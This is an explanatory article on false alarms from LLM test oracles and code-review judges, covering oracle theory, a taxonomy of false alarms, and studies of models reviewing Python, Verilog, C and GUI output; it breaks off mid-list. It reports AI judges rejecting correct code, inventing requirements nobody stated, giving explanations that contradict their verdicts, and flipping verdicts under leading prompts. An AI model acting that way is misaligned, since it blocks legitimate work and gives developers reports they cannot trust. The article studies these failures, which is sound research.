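# False alarms from LLM test oracles: why models report failures that did not happen, and what runtime evidence does about it

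## What an LLM test oracle is and how a false alarm arises

A software test runs a program on some input and then decides whether the program behaved correctly. The test oracle is whatever makes that decision, and the program being tested is the system under test. The oracle can be a person reading the output, or a line of code that compares the output with a known answer. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write such code, and they also read outputs, logs and screenshots and decide themselves whether a test passed. Both kinds of oracle sometimes report a failure that did not occur.

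*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, uses a function named `isLeapYear` as its running example. The function should return `true` for leap years and `false` for all others. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 2000 is a leap year and 1900 is not. Suppose a tester runs `isLeapYear(1900)` and gets `false`. An oracle that has only the rule about dividing by 4 will compute `true` as the right answer and report a failure in a correct program.

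For most programs, there is nowhere to look up the right answer, and working it out by hand takes a lot of effort. This is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the classic pre-LLM survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle D as a function that takes a sequence of test activities (what the tester fed the system and what came back) and returns true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it is not. The survey also defines a "ground truth" oracle G, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has outside trivial cases. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct. An oracle that raises a false alarm is therefore incomplete, and one that lets a fault through is unsound. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

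### Writing the check or giving the verdict

A model that writes a check produces an assertion, a statement that must hold or the test fails, such as `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))`. The machine then runs the assertion, and the model has no further part in the verdict. *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025) gives a typical example. GPT-4 received a test that pushes 2, 3 and 5 onto a stack (a list in which the last item in is the first out) and then removes one item. The test already checked that the stack was not empty. GPT-4 added checks that the removed item is 5, that two items remain and that the top one is now 3. These checks are right for an ordinary stack, but GPT-4 had to supply its own idea of how an ordinary stack behaves.

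An LLM judge gives the verdict itself. It receives the call, the source code, a screenshot or a log, and answers pass or fail. It therefore has to work out what should have happened and, unless it is given a record, what did happen as well. A judge can make up an output that never occurred, while an executed assertion reads the actual return value. Both can rely on a wrong expected result.

In published studies, the model more often writes checks than acts as the judge. Mughal and Bilal count 65 studies in which the model produces an artefact that another mechanism checks, 16 in which the model is the judge, and two in which it validates an oracle from another source.

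### Outcomes, rates and a naming trap

Crossing what the program did with what the oracle reported gives four outcomes.

| | Oracle reports a failure | Oracle passes the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour is wrong** | Real failure, reported | Missed fault |
| **Behaviour is correct** | False alarm | Correct pass |

Two ratios describe how badly an oracle suffers from false alarms, and they have different denominators:

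- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all correct behaviours (the bottom row).
- Precision = real failures reported ÷ all failures reported (the left column).

*RAG-TESTER* (2026) is a tool for testing language models that answer from retrieved documents. Of the 382 failures its oracle reported, 308 were real and 74 were false alarms, so its precision was 308/382, or 80.6%. A majority vote among language models sorted most of these cases, and people reviewed the six that produced no confident consensus, so the figure depends on model judgement. The false alarm rate can't be calculated from these numbers because it also depends on how often the system behaved correctly. The 74 false alarms would be a rate of 1% if the system had behaved correctly 7,400 times, and 50% if it had done so 148 times. Precision also depends on how common real faults are.

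A single summary score can hide false alarms. *ScreenProof* (2026), which tests models that look for display faults in app screenshots, uses a set of 600 Android screenshots, half of them with faults. An oracle that flags every screenshot catches every fault, but only half of its reports are correct. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of faults caught, is 0.67. That looks tolerable, even though the oracle also flags every fault-free screenshot, a false alarm rate of 100%. *ScreenProof* therefore reports false alarms separately.

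Comparing such figures across papers also requires checking how each paper uses its terms. Usually, a "positive" is a reported fault. *GAssert* (2021), which presents a tool that improves assertions automatically, defines a false positive as a correct program state in which the assertion fails, and a false negative as an incorrect state in which it passes. Molina and colleagues use the terms the same way, as does the glossary of the ISTQB, an international body that certifies testers. Its entry for *false negative result*, as reproduced by the testing company imbus, describes a result that fails to identify a defect that is present.

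Other papers use these terms the opposite way. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked models whether a piece of code met its requirements and made correct code the positive class. Rejecting correct code is then a "false negative" and accepting buggy code a "false positive". A reader who skims their introduction could easily take its warning about a high false negative rate to mean that the models let bugs through, when it means that they reject working code. *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation* (2026) likewise uses "false positive" for a comparison that wrongly passes, in a case where two objects count as equal although the values that matter differ. Neither usage is a mistake, since "positive" can mean either that the oracle found a fault or that the code is fine. From here on, "false alarm" means a reported failure that did not occur, and "missed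 fault" means a real failure that the oracle passed, whatever the cited paper calls them.

### Four ways an alarm can be false

An alarm is a claim that an expectation E of what the program should have done conflicts with an observation O of what it did. The claim establishes a failure if and only if the run exercised the behaviour in question, O matches what happened, E matches what should have happened, and E and O are incompatible. In every false alarm, at least one of these conditions is not met.

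**The expectation is wrong.** *RippleGUItester* (2026) is a tool that performs the same actions in a desktop application before and after a code change, then has a model inspect the differences between the screenshots. In Zettlr, a writing application, the model reported a disabled "Rename" button as a bug, but the button should be disabled when nobody has started renaming anything. A test without an LLM judge can have the same defect. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes benchmark tasks that asked an AI agent to write a script but didn't specify a file path, while the tests assumed a particular one, so an agent could do everything the task asked and still fail.

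**The observation is wrong.** The model in *RippleGUItester* also reported an extra edit icon. A stray icon might well be a fault, but this one appeared in neither screenshot.

**The comparison is wrong.** *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists patterns that mark a test failure as probably false. One is a test that requires the same key-value pairs in the same order. If the test expects the leap-year flag and then the year, a program that returns the year first fails, even though the data is the same. The oracle is right about both the expected and the actual contents, but it wrongly treats a difference in order as a conflict.

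**The run was invalid.** Anthropic reports coding-benchmark runs in which the agent's container, the isolated environment it works in, ran out of memory while installing software, before the agent had written any of its solution. Such a failure carries no information about the solution. Models can also cause invalid runs. In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study with 300 execution reports from one enterprise system, a model wrote tests that referred to nonexistent interface elements and functions. The tests timed out waiting for them.

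*RippleGUItester* produced 148 correct reports and 171 false alarms, and the false alarms give some idea of how common each kind is. The grouping below roughly rearranges the paper's own categories.

| Defect | False alarms | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 78 | Screenshots from different moments, or layouts that vary from run to run |
| Observation | 44 | Misread or invented interface elements, and actions the model assumed had taken place |
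| Run | 26 | Clicks that missed their target, or steps that did not replay in the older version |
| Expectation | 20 | Intended behaviour that the model reported as a bug |
| Other | 3 | Mixed cases |

The boundaries between the categories are debatable. A screenshot that catches a half-drawn window accurately shows the wrong moment, and one could class it under observation instead. The proportions are also specific to this tool's design. The tool gives its model real screenshots, an earlier version to compare against and a description of the change's purpose, so the model has to guess comparatively little about what to expect. The proportions would be different for a judge that reads only source code.

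Only some false alarms are hallucinations. A hallucinated inconsistency is a reported mismatch in which the model invented the expectation, the observation or both, as with the edit icon. A false alarm about a sidebar whose panels change order between runs is not a hallucination, because the model correctly described a real difference on the screen.

An alarm can also be true for a bad reason. Suppose `isLeapYear(1900)` returns `true` and a judge objects that the function should refuse all years before 1970. The program is faulty, because 1900 was not a leap year, but the judge's expectation is still wrong. The verdict counts as correct, but anyone who reads the explanation will look for the fault in the wrong place.

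### What running the program could repair

The obvious way to prevent an oracle's false alarms is to give it evidence of what happened. Runtime state is whatever one can record from a run, such as outputs, exceptions, logs, interface properties, stored data and the actions performed. Runtime grounding means basing the verdict on those records so that the judge doesn't have to infer what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that may finish by saying it has booked the flight, when the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Querying the database checks that outcome directly. Similarly, if a log shows that the installation crashed, the judge can recognize that the run was invalid before anyone blames the agent.

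The hypothesis to test is that runtime grounding repairs O and exposes invalid runs, but does not supply E. The leap-year function shows why this might be true. A perfect record of the run establishes that `isLeapYear(1900)` returned `false`, but not that `false` is right. If the program's current behaviour is taken as the expectation, the oracle will pass whatever the program does today, including its bugs. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, call this the Regression Only Trap. Tests that must pass on the current version can catch later regressions, but not faults that version already contains. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) says that generating assertions that capture intended and not merely observed behaviour remains a fundamental challenge for models. At Meta, Becker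 and colleagues describe the true expected behaviour of their systems as "often ill-defined and only partly knowable".

Even calling a crash a failure relies on an expectation from outside the run, the convention that programs should not crash. This convention covers nearly all software, so a recorded exception seems to be enough to identify a failure without a specification. But the convention has gaps. Becker and colleagues list the "not implemented" exception among their signs of a false alarm, because an engineer almost certainly raised it on purpose to mark a function that has no body yet.

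Runtime evidence helps with some wrong comparisons but not others, so they don't fit entirely into either half of the hypothesis. Running the same steps several times can reveal that a layout shifts on its own, but it can't show whether the order of two keys matters, because that depends on what the program is for.

The hypothesis could be wrong. Judges with fuller records of a run might make far fewer errors of expectation, as well as fewer errors of observation. That would mean many apparent errors about what a program should do were really errors about what it did.

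### Where the expectation comes from

If the run does not supply E, something else has to. Mughal and Bilal's review groups studies by the source of the oracle's authority, meaning what one would point to when defending a pass or a fail. They screened 2,436 database records, followed citations from the studies they kept, and assigned each of the resulting 83 studies one primary source. The table applies their seven categories to the leap-year function.

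| Source of authority | What one would point to for `isLeapYear(1900)` | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Documentation that contains the century rule | 35 |
| Current implementation | The present code, or the tests that already exist for it | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Whatever the model learned about calendars in training | 17 |
| A person | A tester's criterion for this judgement | 7 |
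| Reference implementation | The answer from a separate date library | 5 |
| Prior version | The answer from the previous release | 2 |
| Implicit signals | The absence of a crash or malformed output | 0 |

The zero partly reflects the review's scope, since detecting a crash doesn't require an LLM. Four studies do use such signals in a secondary role. The "reference" category also covers a weaker variant in which the model writes several implementations and takes the result they agree on as the expected answer. If all of them omit the century rule, they will agree on the wrong result for 1900.

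An oracle's source is separate from its mechanism, which is how it computes pass or fail. "LLM-as-a-judge" is a mechanism, and the 22 studies that use it draw on five of the seven sources, most often the model's own knowledge (nine) and a specification (eight). Two judges can run the same model with nearly the same prompt, but only one may have the requirements document. A developer who disputes an alarm can check that judge's verdict against the document, but has no such reference for the other judge. Mughal and Bilal warn that an oracle resting only on the model's knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. Seven of the 17 studies in that category concern mobile apps, graphical interfaces or autonomous driving, where machine-checkable specifications are rarely available.

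The paper presents its ranking of sources by trustworthiness as a conceptual claim, not a measured one. It gives no error rates, and a bad specification can be less trustworthy than a well-tested reference program. Asking where E comes from still helps someone decide whether to believe an alarm, because the answer shows which document, program or person to check E against.

### What the literature reports about failures

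These studies discuss hallucination more than any other hazard. Mughal and Bilal define it as the model asserting behaviour the system does not exhibit, and find that 60 of the 83 studies engage with it. Forty-four studies observed it in their own results, and 46 apply some countermeasure. The definition covers two different defects. One is a wrong expectation, as when a model writes `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))`, which a correct program would fail. The other is a wrong observation, as when a judge describes an icon that was never drawn. If the hypothesis about runtime grounding is right, better records will reduce wrong observations but not wrong expectations, so a count that merges the two cannot show how much of the problem such records would solve.

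Only 11 studies in the review report over-strict oracles, which reject correct behaviour and so raise false alarms, while 38 report weak or missing assertions, which let faults through. Mughal and Bilal caution that how often studies report a failure may not match how often it happens. False alarms may be underreported because the most common countermeasure in their corpus is to run each candidate oracle and discard it if it does not compile or if it rejects behaviour known to be correct. This filter removes over-strict assertions before anyone counts them, but leaves weak ones in place. It also requires a version of the program already known to be correct, which a team testing a new change does not have.

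Results from tools run on new code changes suggest the opposite of the count of 11. More than half of the reports from *RippleGUItester* were false alarms. At Meta, after automatic filters and human reviewers had discarded the least likely test failures, Becker and colleagues took 41 suspicious ones to the engineers responsible, and eight were real faults. This low yield is unsurprising, because Meta generates these tests to fail on a proposed change and most changes are sound. Anyone who runs an oracle to look for new bugs is in the same situation.

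## Why models reject correct code when they only read it

The simplest kind of LLM judge receives a requirement and a piece of code and judges whether the code meets the requirement without running it. It has to predict what the code would do, so it can be wrong about what the code does as well as what the code should do.

Jin and Chen found that models reject a large share of correct programs, a tendency they call overcorrection. The rejection rate depends heavily on the model, the prompt and the task. In one large study of C programs, most errors came instead from accepting incorrect programs.

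### Five models and three prompts

Jin and Chen paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of more than 700 Python tasks. The tasks come from HumanEval and MBPP, two public benchmarks of short programming problems with reference solutions, and QuixBugs, a small public benchmark of algorithms with known defects. The model saw the requirement and one of the two programs, but no tests. Because every task has both versions, Jin and Chen could count false alarms and missed faults on the same tasks.

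There were three prompts:

- Direct: the model answers only yes or no.
- Direct + Explain: the model answers yes or no, then gives a short reason.
- Full: the model answers yes or no and, if the answer is no, explains what is wrong and writes corrected code.

The table shows false alarm rates, which the paper calls false negative rates, as percentages. Each cell lists the rates for Direct, Direct + Explain and Full, in that order.

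| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 58.5 / 73.2 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 35.0 / 45.0 / 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 23.2 / 34.1 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 25.0 / 22.5 / 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 34.1 / 36.0 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 40.0 / 40.0 / 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 86.6 / 84.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 52.5 / 87.5 / 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 31.1 / 48.8 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 40.0 / 32.5 / 62.5 |

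GPT-4o reacted most strongly to the longer prompts. On MBPP, it rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones under the Direct prompt. Under the Full prompt, it rejected 451 correct programs and accepted almost no buggy ones. The longer prompt therefore caught at most 19 more buggy programs and raised 267 more false alarms, at least 14 for each additional buggy program caught. A rejection also became less informative, because the share of correct programs rejected rose from 36% to 88%, while the share of buggy programs rejected rose only from 96% to nearly all.

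Asking for a fix had a more consistent effect than asking for an explanation. The false alarm rate was higher under Full than under Direct in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding only an explanation raised the rate sharply for GPT-4o and Llama, hardly changed it for Gemini, and lowered it for Mistral on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, however, Mistral's missed faults rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

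Differences of a few percentage points mean little in these results, because the paper gives both 36.0% and 46.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval under the Full prompt. Jin and Chen also used only one wording of each prompt, and they say that using several paraphrases would have made the design stronger.

The rates are also accurate only if every reference solution is right. Jin and Chen acknowledge that some requirements allow more than one plausible reading, so a model may reject a reference solution because it reads the requirement differently. Such cases probably exist, but they can't explain the highest rates. GPT-4o accepted 64% of the MBPP solutions under the Direct prompt but 12% under the Full prompt, and the requirements were the same.

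### What the models objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 wrong rejections by the main reason the model gave. Four of their twelve categories cover 87.2% of the cases, and the table gives an invented example of each. The last column shows whether the expectation or the observation is at fault. That distinction is not part of their taxonomy, and the column is only one possible interpretation.

| Reason | Share | Invented example | What the model made up |
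|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "`isLeapYear(1900)` returns `true`." It returns `false`. | Observation |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | "`isLeapYear` must raise an error for negative years." The requirement does not mention them. | Expectation |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "`leapYearsBetween(2000, 2008)` leaves out 2008." The loop includes it. | Observation |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "`nextLeapYear(2004)` should return 2004." The requirement asks for the first leap year after the given one. | Expectation |

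For the logic error, suppose `isLeapYear` returns the value of `y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)`, where `%` gives the remainder of a division. For 1900, the part before `and` is true and both conditions in the brackets are false, so the function correctly returns `false`. A model that ignores the part in brackets will conclude that the function returns `true`. The model is right that the result should be `false`, but it reports an output that never occurs. In the boundary example, a Python loop over `range(start, end + 1)` includes `end`, but a model that overlooks the `+ 1` will report a missing year.

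The model describes the code correctly in both the added-requirement and misread-specification examples, but it is wrong about what the code is required to do. In the first, the function does not raise an error for negative years, and no requirement says it should. In the second, the code returns 2008 for 2004, but the model misreads the specification and thinks this is wrong.

The distinction affects which wrong rejections running the code could correct. Calling `isLeapYear(1900)` immediately refutes the logic error, but calling `isLeapYear(-4)` only confirms that no error occurs, which the model already said. On this reading, even a perfect record of the run would not correct added requirements and misread specifications, which together account for 25.8% of the wrong rejections. It would correct many of the logic and boundary errors, which account for 61.4%.

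That second figure is an upper estimate for those two categories. "Logic error" is a broad label for claims that the algorithm is wrong or missing a step, and Jin and Chen note that the models often gave no checkable counterexample. Some of these claims probably come from a mistaken idea of the correct answer. A boundary complaint can have the same cause, for example if the model interprets "between" as excluding the last year.

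The remaining categories include imagined crashes, unspecified edge cases, assumed input types, and rare complaints about rounding, speed or style. The models mostly claimed that working code would behave wrongly, and a developer can't dismiss such a claim as easily as a remark about style.

Newer models gave similar reasons when reviewing code in a different language. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had models review short hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. In some rejections, the models misapplied a Verilog rule, such as the one that sets how many bits an intermediate result has, and so got the circuit's behaviour wrong. In others, they invented requirements about timing or how the circuit resets. In a third group, they objected to legal constructs from SystemVerilog, the language's successor.

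### Explanations that do not support the verdict

A developer might catch a bad rejection by reading the model's explanation and seeing whether it makes sense. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported its verdict, and told it to judge only that, without assessing the code.

GPT-4o contradicted itself 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself 147 times, and in 88% of those cases it accepted code while describing a defect in it. Llama and Mistral also mostly accepted code they described as defective, while Claude's contradictions were more balanced between the two kinds. Asking for a fix as well as an explanation made GPT-4o less consistent on all three benchmarks. It made Gemini more consistent on HumanEval and MBPP but less consistent on QuixBugs. GPT-4o graded all the models'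 explanations, including its own, which weakens this check.

Filtering out contradictions would therefore remove few of GPT-4o's false alarms, because in most cases it gave a coherent argument for a false conclusion. The 93% amounts to about 57 cases, while the rates in the first table imply that GPT-4o wrongly rejected code roughly 1,100 times under the two prompts that ask for explanations.

Models can also correctly reject buggy code but misdiagnose the bug. Jin and Chen compared models' explanations with the known fault in cases where the models rightly rejected buggy code under the Full prompt. GPT-4o named the right symptom in 95–100% of cases, depending on the benchmark, but the right type of bug in only 58–71%. The symptom is easy to name because "incorrect output" describes most buggy programs. In one case, a digit-counting function looped until a number reached the wrong value.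 The model correctly predicted the function's wrong results but said that part of the algorithm was missing, when only one constant was wrong. Models did best when something was missing, matching the bug type in 81% of those cases. When the code contained unnecessary logic, they named the wrong type 55% of the time.

Mahmud found that the same problem was worst in models that reject often. Across all models, 94% of correct rejections cited the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy designs as buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them. A model that rejects nearly everything will label most buggy designs as buggy, whether or not it has identified the defects.

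### Why asking for more can make the verdict worse

Jin and Chen offer several explanations for overcorrection, and their data support them to different degrees.

One possible explanation is that a request for a fix suggests there is something to fix. False alarms increased whenever the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, but this doesn't establish that the suggestion caused the increase. The Full prompt asks for a fix only if the answer is no, so taken literally it doesn't presuppose a fault. Another possibility, acknowledged in the paper, is that a longer prompt implies a stricter standard, under which good practice or speed also counts. A control prompt of the same length that asked for something neutral, such as a summary, would help separate these possibilities, but the experiment had none.

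Another possible explanation is that models report a bug because it is common, without checking whether the code contains it. Off-by-one mistakes are frequent in real code, so a model may report one whenever it sees a loop boundary. The 553 boundary complaints, 169 of them from GPT-4o, are consistent with this explanation. But the taxonomy only covers what the models wrote, so it can't confirm how they reached their conclusions.

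The models also had to work out what the code would do without running it, so every claim about an output or a crash was an inference. For correct programs, the claimed failures were false. It is less clear whether mistakes in tracing the code caused the rejections. In both prompts with explanations, the model gave its verdict before its reasons. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it reasons in hidden text beforehand, an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have influenced it. The explanation may instead justify a decision the model had already made.

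For the same reason, the experiment shows how a judge behaves when it knows it will have to explain or repair its answer afterwards, not that reasoning makes judges worse. Mahmud tested the order of verdict and reason separately. The standard prompt asked for the verdict first and then a short reason. Mahmud independently varied whether the reason came first and whether the model had to trace the signals and timing step by step. This test used three models that tend to give short answers, including GPT-4.1.

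- Putting the reason first, with no other change, raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average.
- Asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict tripled the length of the answers and lowered accuracy by about 1 point.
- Doing both raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points, mostly because false alarms fell.

In 15 answers to the standard prompt, a model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite conclusion in its explanation. Gemma 4, for example, accepted a circuit that was supposed to compute XNOR (true when two inputs are equal), but its explanation correctly identified the circuit as XOR, which is the reverse. When the models explained their reasoning before giving a verdict, they got all 15 right.

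Models that already reasoned at length before answering changed little. The easiest change to try with a judge that rejects too much is therefore to move the verdict to the end of its answer. Asking the same model several times does not help much. Mahmud drew five answers per item from three commercial models, and all five agreed on 93–94% of the items. Taking the majority answer lowered accuracy by 0 to 1.3 points, so most of the errors were systematic.

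### Making the model state both sides first

An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same three benchmarks. Jin and Chen also found that asking for explanations and fixes usually increased false alarms. They then designed two prompts that put the analysis before the verdict and leave out the fix.

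The two-phase prompt makes the expectation explicit by having the model list what the code has to do, including edge cases and constraints, from the requirement alone. The model then goes through the code and marks each obligation as satisfied or not before it gives a verdict. The behavioural comparison prompt makes the observation explicit too, by having the model also describe what the code actually does and compare the two descriptions point by point.

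The paper reports the percentage of correct programs that each model accepted. Subtracting that percentage from 100 gives these false alarm rates for the Direct, two-phase and behavioural comparison prompts, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.6 / 28.0 / 14.6 | 36.3 / 51.7 / 31.1 | 37.5 / 30.0 / 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.9 / 32.3 / 26.2 | 33.5 / 30.9 / 37.5 | 27.5 / 17.5 / 15.0 |
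| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.0 / 17.1 / 22.0 | 43.1 / 33.9 / 37.3 | 20.0 / 22.5 / 17.5 |

The two-phase prompt lowered the rate in seven of the nine cells, but it made GPT-4o considerably worse on MBPP. The paper doesn't explain why. It may be because MBPP requirements are often only a sentence long, so a model told to list edge cases and constraints has to make some up.

There are two reasons for caution about these gains. The 2025 experiment used only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored perfectly, and the results can't show whether the new prompts also make models miss more bugs. The baseline is also unstable. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on HumanEval under the Direct prompt is 47.6% in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 one, a gap about as large as the improvement from the two-phase prompt.

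### Whether newer models still do it

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. Two studies from November 2026 tested newer ones.

Mahmud collected 114 hardware designs, each with a specification, a correct version and a buggy version, and confirmed the labels by simulation. Across 12 model configurations, the models rejected 325 correct designs and missed 59 bugs. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, so they differed mainly in false alarms. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs, with or without extended thinking, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 5.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini rejected between 11% and 16%. The false alarm rate was 28.9% for GPT-5.4, 38.6% for Gemma 4 31B, 41.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, 53.5% for GPT-4.1 mini and 58.8% for GPT-4.1.

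A model can therefore read code without wrongly rejecting much of it, at least when the code is short. The designs had 6 to 134 lines, and most came from a public benchmark whose solutions may be in the models' training data. The labels were also imperfect. Only one design labeled correct was rejected by all 12 reviewers, and its specification turned out to disagree with the reference solution, so it is worth rechecking the label when every model rejects a program.

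Mahmud's study also gives a reason to doubt the low missed-fault rates in experiments that use artificial bugs, as Jin and Chen's largely do. For 42 designs, it had both a real bug, made by a code-writing model, and an artificial one, made by a single small change. In 504 reviews of each kind, the reviewers missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one 9 times. False alarms were nearly the same in both sets because the correct designs were the same.

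Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used larger programs and more recent models. They had ten coding agents make changes to real open-source Python projects, and used hidden tests to find the wrong ones. Each of the ten models then reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations and 1,090 correct ones of the same requests, with no indication of who had written them. The reviewers could write and run their own tests as well as read the code, and did so in nearly all reviews.

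| Reviewer | False alarm rate (%) | Missed-fault rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.4 | 40.4 |
| GPT-6.1 | 57.1 | 41.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 41.5 | 54.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.8 | 77.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.5 | 92.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.8 | 88.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 | 92.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1.2 | 90.5 |

The three GPT models rejected about half of the correct code, while the other models accepted nearly all code, correct or not. Neither group could reliably tell correct code from wrong code. GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of the wrong implementations and 58.4% of the correct ones, so its rejections carried almost no information about whether the code was correct. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 18.8% of pairs.

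These bugs were unusually hard to find because an agent submitted its work only when it believed the request was complete, so any remaining mistakes were ones it had overlooked. This helps explain why reviewers missed many faults, but not why the GPT models rejected so much correct code. They rejected 45–61% of correct implementations by other models, compared with 14–34% of their own. All ten reviewers had the same task, so whether a reviewer tended to miss faults or reject correct code must depend partly on the model.

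Models show a similar split when they judge text instead of programs. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on correct and falsified definitions of technical terms. One model detected 96.2% of the falsified definitions but also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model to accept most of the correct definitions (74.6%), but it also accepted many falsified ones.

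### When missed faults outnumber false alarms

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of overcorrection: models accepted faulty code more often than they rejected correct code. The study gave 14 models 500 tasks, each pairing a C program with one property, such as always terminating or never causing an integer overflow. Half of the programs violated their property. In 6,994 evaluations, the models missed 1,069 violations (about 31% of the faulty cases) and raised 148 false alarms (about 4% of the correct ones).

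The 14 models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek R1 and V3.2, two sizes of GPT-OSS, four Qwen3 models and three from Mistral. They were given only the source code, not the traces mentioned in the paper's title. Those traces come from symbolic execution, which analyses a program for many possible inputs at once by treating the inputs as unknowns. Bayer and colleagues later used them to train one small model.

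Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both this study and the 2026 study by Jin and Chen. On Jin and Chen's Python tasks, it rejected 26–62% of the correct programs and missed at most 7% of the bugs. On this study's C tasks, it failed to confirm 5% of the correct programs and missed 16% of the violations. Because the same model made mostly opposite errors in the two studies, the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results.

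At least four differences between the experiments could explain this:

- **The expectation.** Bayer and colleagues defined each property precisely and told the models to answer "OKAY" even if the code had other problems. That leaves little room for added requirements. A Python task described in a few sentences leaves much more.
- **The kind of fault.** A violation may occur only for one unusual input, and a model that doesn't think of that input has no reason to object. This accounted for 44% of the missed violations. A planted bug in a short Python function often gives wrong results for ordinary inputs.
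- **The length of the code.** Qwen3-32B caught 90% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 32% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. For most models, the ability to confirm correct programs hardly changed with length.
- **The order of the answer.** The C prompt told the models to go through the code step by step and put the verdict at the end. The Python prompts asked for the verdict first.

No experiment has varied all four separately, so it isn't possible to say how much each contributes.

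Models also replaced the expectation with their own even when it was clearly defined. In 27% of the missed violations, the model found the problem and then dismissed it. For instance, Devstral 2 noticed that a program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure but accepted this because the extra byte would probably not cause a crash, even though the prompt explicitly forbade any access outside the structure. In the Python experiments, models had instead added requirements that nobody had stated.

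The false alarms in the C study also had mixed causes. Bayer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, itself one of the 14 models, to classify them. It attributed 73 of the 148 to faulty reasoning about the program, 39 to excessive caution, 28 to a misunderstanding of the property and 7 to invented bugs. Of the 28 misunderstandings, 23 concerned termination.

Small changes in a prompt's framing can move a verdict in either direction. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), a study of code smells (signs of poor design), rewording the prompt without changing the code reversed 40–72% of the verdicts. When the prompt said that the code had already passed static analysis, an automated check of the source, both models in the study gave verdicts consistent with that claim. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a Qwen3 judge compared two programs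 under a neutral prompt and chose the incorrect one because it flagged a possible fault in the correct one. Under a prompt that favoured the correct program, the judge described that program as correct and efficient.

A model can learn to miss fewer faults without raising more false alarms. Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 symbolic execution traces of proven bugs and let it reason before answering. It then caught 67.3% of violations, up from 49.4%. The share of correct programs it confirmed fell from 90.7% to 78.0% because it more often ran out of space before reaching a verdict. When it did reach one, it confirmed 90.8% of the correct programs, compared with 91.2% before. The training made the small model better at working out what code does, whereas longer prompts had only made GPT-4o more willing to reject it.

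## How models misread a running interface

When a model judges a running interface, a tool performs actions such as clicking a button and gives the model a screenshot of the result. The model therefore doesn't have to predict what the program will do, as it would if it only read the code. Several tools of this kind still raise more false alarms than correct reports, even though seeing the result should prevent most wrong observations. A screenshot shows the screen at only one moment, the actions before it may not have worked, and the model still has to work out what the screen means.

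### From a click to a verdict

Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026), in *ARIA*, describe a typical design for testing the touchscreen system of a car. A tester writes one sentence that says where to go, what to do and what result to check. Four instances of a language model then take turns:

1. The first looks at a screenshot and chooses the next action, such as opening the settings.
2. The second finds the matching item in the element tree, a text listing of what is on the screen with identifiers, labels and coordinates.
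3. The third looks at a cropped picture of that item and accepts or rejects the choice.
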